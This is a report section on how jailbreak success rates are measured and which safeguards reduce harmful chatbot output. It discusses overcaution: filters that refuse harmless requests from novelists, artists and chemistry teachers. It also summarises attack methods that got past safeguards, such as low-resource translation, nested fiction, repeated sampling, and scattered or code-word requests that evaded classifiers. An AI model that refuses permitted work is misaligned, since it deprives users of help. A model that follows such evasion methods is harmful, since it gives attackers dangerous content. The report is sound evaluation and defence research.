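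The same study had people label 6,642 answers and found that four automated judges were barely better than chance on a sample in which half the answers were harmful. The test was unusually hard because another automated judge had already classified every answer as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The judges would do better on a typical mixture of answers.

### Eight attacks, three judges

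Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by running eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). They scored the results with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives the success rates averaged across the three models.

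| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little online text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested science fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised meaningless suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search for prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
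| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked as the most successful under two judges and the least successful under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they give no help with the request either. Compared with the StrongREJECT judge, the classifier gave translation a much higher success rate and nested fiction a much lower one, so it wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient.

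A second experiment changed the number of attempts and how the search was arranged. On Vicuna, with the StrongREJECT judge, rewriting had originally scored 64% using five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while nested fiction had scored 32% with one answer per request. When the researchers cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds and gave nested fiction five answers per request, rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. Because rewriting lost both attempts and starting points, the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

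In a third experiment, the team sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 100 times at a common default temperature. With a single attempt, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text, but the informal reading suggests that repeated attempts produced real harmful answers to many requests the model had first refused.

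The study has serious limits as a guide to current products. Two of its models date from 2023 and the third from 2025, and all are much smaller than the models behind today's main chatbots. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% for one model has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment or check the StrongREJECT judge against independent human labels, and they used the same Qwen model to help construct two of the attacks. They also adapted the attacks to their own computers, so the table isn't a fair ranking. These limits matter less for the main finding, because sampling error can't explain a gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, and the translated requests show what caused much of it.

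### JailMeter

An attack can fill an answer with role-play or other material that distracts a judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this material before judging the answer. The method splits the answer into pieces and extracts those relevant to the original request. It then rates the selection for relevance and conciseness, and revises it until the ratings stop improving. Finally, it uses only the extracted pieces to decide whether the model understood the request and answered it completely.

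The researchers tested JailMeter on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no explicit refusal, 73 of which they had labelled as successful jailbreaks. JailMeter matched all but nine of the labels (97.27%). A judge that labelled every answer a failure would have matched 77.9%, as one of the older judges in the comparison did. StrongREJECT matched 80.9% but found only about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks.

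Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, later ran six judges on the same 330 answers and got quite different results. StrongREJECT's agreement rose to 93.0%, and JailMeter ranked below it. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, ranked first with 95.2%. The JailMeter team had run most of the judges on GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a newer Qwen model, which probably explains much of the change. A study therefore has to name both its scoring method and the model that applied it.

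JailMeter's requirement that an answer be complete is also debatable, since half of a dangerous set of instructions may still help someone. How partial answers are counted can greatly change the success rate. When Niloy and Rahaman disguised requests with codes and unusual spellings, their language-model judge rated 62.3% of the answers partly or fully harmful, but 7.1% fully harmful.

### Reporting a range

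Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often publish only the result for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend also reporting the average across settings and a combined figure, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. They tested nine settings of one attack on the open model Mistral 7B. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but the combined figure was 88% because different settings worked on different requests. The average helps readers judge how typical the best result is, while defenders need the combined figure to see how many requests remain exposed. Both figures depend on which settings the researchers include, and the combined figure is also higher because it allows more attempts per request.

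Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, propose measuring how the risk of a harmful answer varies with its first token. They force the model to start with each of its 100 most likely first tokens, generate 100 continuations of each, and record the share judged harmful. This can distinguish two models with the same attack success rate. Suppose one has a 5% risk whatever the first token, while the other is safe after most first tokens but usually harmful after a few unlikely ones. A developer could make the second model much safer by steering it away from those few tokens. The method needs 10,000 answers per prompt and access to the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

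### Comparing two published rates

To compare two attack success rates, a reader needs to know whether the studies used the same requests, number of attempts, judge and success threshold, and which model versions and settings they tested. The requests also need more scrutiny than they usually get, because some may not be harmful. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, answering only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. A model can therefore get a high attack success rate on such a set by being reasonably helpful.

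Even the same judge can be unfair if it makes different mistakes on different models. Its expected result is

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is its false positive rate. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model's answers, it will report 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the second, it will report 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the first model looks considerably less safe.

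Even an accurate, high attack success rate doesn't show that the answers would cause harm. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but instructions can have both qualities and still not work. It also uses requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model gives an attacker anything new. GAO's investigators went further and asked experts whether the chatbots' attack plans were feasible. Harassment or a sexualised picture of a real person, though, can itself do harm, whether or not it contains accurate information.

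## Safeguards against harmful output and what they cost

Attack success rates can also measure how much a safeguard helps. Developers can add safeguards at several points, from choosing the training data to banning users after release. Every safeguard misses some attacks, and most make the product more expensive to run or less useful to honest users.

### Training data and concept removal

Developers can leave harmful material out of the training data. OpenAI (2025) says it filters out child sexual abuse material, and it told a US senator in a letter that it also removes sexually explicit material.

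Filtering training data is easiest when the material has no legitimate use. Chemistry is harder to filter because the same textbook can help a student or someone making a poison. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models kept their other abilities and were hard to teach the missing subject later. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection in a chatbot that can search the web.

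Developers may also want to remove a subject from a finished model, because training a new one is expensive. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for image generators in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. At each step of making a picture, the generator predicts which part of the image is noise. The method retrains it so that, when a request contains the unwanted concept, the prediction becomes

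u − η × (c − u)

where u is the original generator's prediction without any request, c is its prediction with the concept in the request, and η sets the strength. The difference c − u is the push that the word gives towards pictures of the concept, and the minus sign turns it into a push away. After this training, the word "nudity" should steer a picture away from nudity.

A generator may still be able to draw a concept after erasure. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues used special inputs to bring back concepts that other researchers had tried to erase, leaving the generators themselves unchanged. The erasure methods had apparently changed how the generators responded to certain words more than what the generators could draw. Finding these inputs required access to the generator's internals, so the weakness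 matters most for models that anyone can download.

### Training on attacks and answering in part

Developers also collect jailbreaks, pair them with safe answers and add them to the safety training. This works well against attacks that resemble the examples. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks on six models. Role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now" were very effective against Vicuna, an open model from 2023. "Do Anything Now" succeeded on 95% of harmful requests with Vicuna, but on none with GPT-4o and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. For the two newer models, both rates were lower than with no attack (7% and 5%, respectively).

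An attack that hid the request inside a structured format still succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 attempts at each request, compared with five for the role-play prompts, but with the same 36 attempts, only 8% and 6% of plain requests succeeded, respectively. Training against a known disguise evidently gave these models little protection from an unfamiliar one.

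Safety training doesn't have to offer only a choice between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. During training, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both ratings between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products react dangerously and how to get the most gas out of them. Full instructions might score 1 × 0 = 0 and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a warning about which products to keep apart might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

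Giving only the safe part of an answer reduces over-refusal when a question has both innocent and harmful uses, because the response no longer depends on guessing the user's intentions. But the model has to separate the safe part from the rest. An attacker can also ask for several individually harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them later.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about how well guard models protect a chatbot. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

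The developers generate the training data from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generates requests that cover all the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and reword these examples and wrap some of them in known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The developers also add ordinary harmless requests and answers, so that the classifiers learn not to block everything that mentions chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

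One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, to avoid catching harmful text too late, as Character.AI's filter did. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The developers found that the classifier improved when they trained it on the highest estimate so far,

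score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate after token t. This matches how the product works, because a later drop in the estimate can't restart an answer that the system has already stopped.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and the central estimate is 4,720. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One reported jailbreak at first seemed to succeed, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

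The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than Anthropic would accept in a product. The researchers ran an automated test on a later version, using jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The classifiers raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to over 95%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, not on this later version with its low refusal rate. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its bug bounty programme, which pays people for successful attacks, produced one universal jailbreak.

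### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described two weaknesses of the original design. An attacker could scatter parts of a forbidden request through harmless text and have the chatbot reassemble them, or get the chatbot to answer in code words. The input classifier then detected nothing forbidden in the request, and the output classifier detected nothing in the answer.

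Disguises like these made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find a disguise that weakens the chatbot less.

A single "exchange classifier" first replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It reads the answer together with the request, which makes code words easier to spot. It needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so a smaller classifier was later used to check everything and send only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger one.

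In the final version, the first check is a probe, which takes numbers the chatbot already calculates as it writes, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate model. During training, they average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score weights the probe's and classifier's scores almost equally.

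The table compares the designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Share of real traffic flagged | Computing cost compared with the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, newly built for the comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
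| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the third design in the table, but outside experts found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

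The evidence for the saving in computing is stronger than the evidence for the improvement in security. Anthropic reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed, down from 23.7%. But one flaw is too few to give a reliable rate. If the original and final designs were equally weak, the final one would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time.

Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. A newly built version of the original design flagged only 0.073% of requests, so most of that drop didn't come from the new design. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers flagged requests in Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without blocking them. It counts every flagged request, harmful or not, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower.

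All these tests concerned weapons. A social network could use the same method with rules about harassment, but harassment often depends on the relationship between two people, and a classifier that processes one conversation with a chatbot can't detect that relationship.

### Two filters that each miss 10%

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks get past both.

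Now suppose that 80 of 1,000 attacks use a language that neither filter can read, and each filter also misses 20 of the other 920. Each still misses 100 attacks, or 10%. But together they miss all 80 attacks in the unreadable language and probably none or one of the rest, which makes about 8%. In general, if both filters miss a share m of attacks,

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With m at 10%, the combined share is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. In the last case, the second filter adds nothing.

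Luo and Han measured how much different guard models, used to check answers, reduced the success of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The last column shows what each combination would achieve if the guards' mistakes were independent.

| Guard models checking the answer | Measured reduction in attack success | Reduction if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67.0% | |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | |
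| Both | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Both, plus GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| All three, plus YuFeng-XGuard | 87.6% | 97.3% |

With all four guards, 12.4% of the original attack success remained, more than four times the 2.7% expected if the guards failed independently. That prediction is rough because the measured figures are averages over several attacks and count the guards as failing on a request if any attempt at it works. Still, the third and fourth guards clearly added much less than the first two.

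Developers can look for filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on the same jailbreaks and found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

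Adding filters can also increase over-refusal. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and either one can stop an answer, together they can wrongly block up to 4%. Anthropic's two-stage designs limit this because a flag from the first stage only triggers a closer check.

### CASCADE's three combinations

CASCADE, published in September 2026, tested combinations drawn from 15 safeguards that an operator can add without retraining the chatbot. Some check the request, some change its wording or add instructions, and some check the answer. Changing the request did little by itself, reducing attack success by between 2% and 31%. Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities:

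| Priority | Safeguards | Reduction in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two guards on the request, a change to its wording, three guards on the answer | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Two guards on the request, two on the answer | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two smaller guards on the request | 86.7% | 9.6% | None |

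Answer quality here means how often a judging model rated the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions above those of a reference model. Luo and Han describe the loss as minimal, but it might matter to a company whose customers can easily switch to another chatbot.

The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. The largest combination slightly improved answer quality on GPT-5.4-mini and barely affected it on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The low-memory combination reduced quality by 6.3% and 10.1%.

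These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, so none of the attacks was designed to beat the safeguards. They left out conversations that become harmful gradually. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials.

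### Limits on product features

A developer can also leave out a risky feature or restrict it. If an app doesn't accept photos, no prompt can make it undress a stranger in one, however cleverly someone words the request. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends considering misuse from the earliest stage, especially in products with uploads, image editing or messaging, because adding protections to a complex product later is harder. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

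Disabling a feature takes it away from everyone, including the great majority who would never misuse it. A narrower rule, such as a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes, keeps more of the feature but depends on software to recognise the forbidden edits. The rule also has to cover every product that uses the generator, which X's January rule for Grok reportedly did not.

### Monitoring, warnings and bans

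After release, companies look for misuse that the other safeguards missed. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known child abuse images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for new ones.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for images of child sexual abuse, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). The classifier can also indicate whether an image may be AI-generated. In a test on uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). By that estimate, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1/0.52), so human reviewers would see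 fewer harmless images.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported mixed but useful results. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. They did not confirm the other 28%, which is why a person should check a flag before anyone is accused. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST provides free software for both tasks, so small platforms can qualify too.

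When users try to find abusive material, ChatGPT now also interrupts them with a warning and directions to specialist help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. This approach makes sense for people who might still be persuaded to stop, but determined users can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors.

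### Harmless requests that safeguards refuse

Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on which requests the testers use. Anthropic's final classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In CASCADE, the two larger combinations refused 7.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from the XSTest set. Without safeguards, neither model refused any of them. If 1% of a service's traffic resembled XSTest, refusing 8% of it would add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

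An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore be refused regularly on a service whose overall refusal rate is tiny.

XSTest doesn't measure every drawback of a safeguard either. CASCADE's low-memory combination wrongly refused only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, so a developer who measured only refusals would have chosen it. But on both newer models, it reduced the quality of ordinary answers more than the other combinations did.

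Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by Lan Gao, studied how users experience these mistakes. They read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in such tools. Users generally said the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but novelists complained that filters rejected violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists had trouble with ambiguous words. The same request could be accepted once and rejected the next time. One user stopped using a tool after becoming "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings". A count of refusals would not capture this effect, because the user no longer sends requests.

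The study's evidence about policies is stronger than its evidence about users' experiences. Most companies listed what they prohibited, but few explained clearly how to appeal. Users described slow appeals and generic explanations, but people with complaints are more likely to post about moderation, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

The researchers recommend giving clearer reasons for decisions and, where possible, using warnings instead of blocks. A warning suits a violent scene in a novel much better than a request for a sexual image of a classmate. They also suggest publishing lists of banned terms. These lists would help both honest users and attackers rephrase their requests, so explaining the rule without listing the words seems a better compromise.

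### Business choices and incomplete filters

Some harmful output results from business choices, as critics often say, and some occurs because no filter is complete, as companies point out. X was able to announce a block on Grok's undressing of real people within weeks once the scandal grew. By contrast, attacks got past Anthropic's original classifiers even though the company had spent heavily to build and test them. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

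As safeguards get cheaper, companies that know about them have less excuse for not using them. A company could plausibly call good classifiers too expensive when they added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, but that argument is weak at 1%. Smaller companies can fairly reply that the 1% leaves out the cost of developing the classifiers and paying people to test them with attacks.

Even when a filter can't catch everything, the company still decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, although "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts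 that careful work will be enough for much more powerful ones. He also notes that Anthropic only sometimes accepts commercial losses for safety.

In the same essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage saying the company had found these classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised requests and give an attacker better help each time a filter fails, so a miss rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for its successor.

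The pause is good evidence that a company can hold back a product when its filters are inadequate, but weaker evidence that companies will do so reliably, because Anthropic set the standard and decides when its classifiers meet it. Johnson reports that outside evaluators, including the research group METR, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so others have a chance to check. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors don't always punish caution. The company still gives up sales while it waits, and a competitor with weaker filters can make those sales instead.
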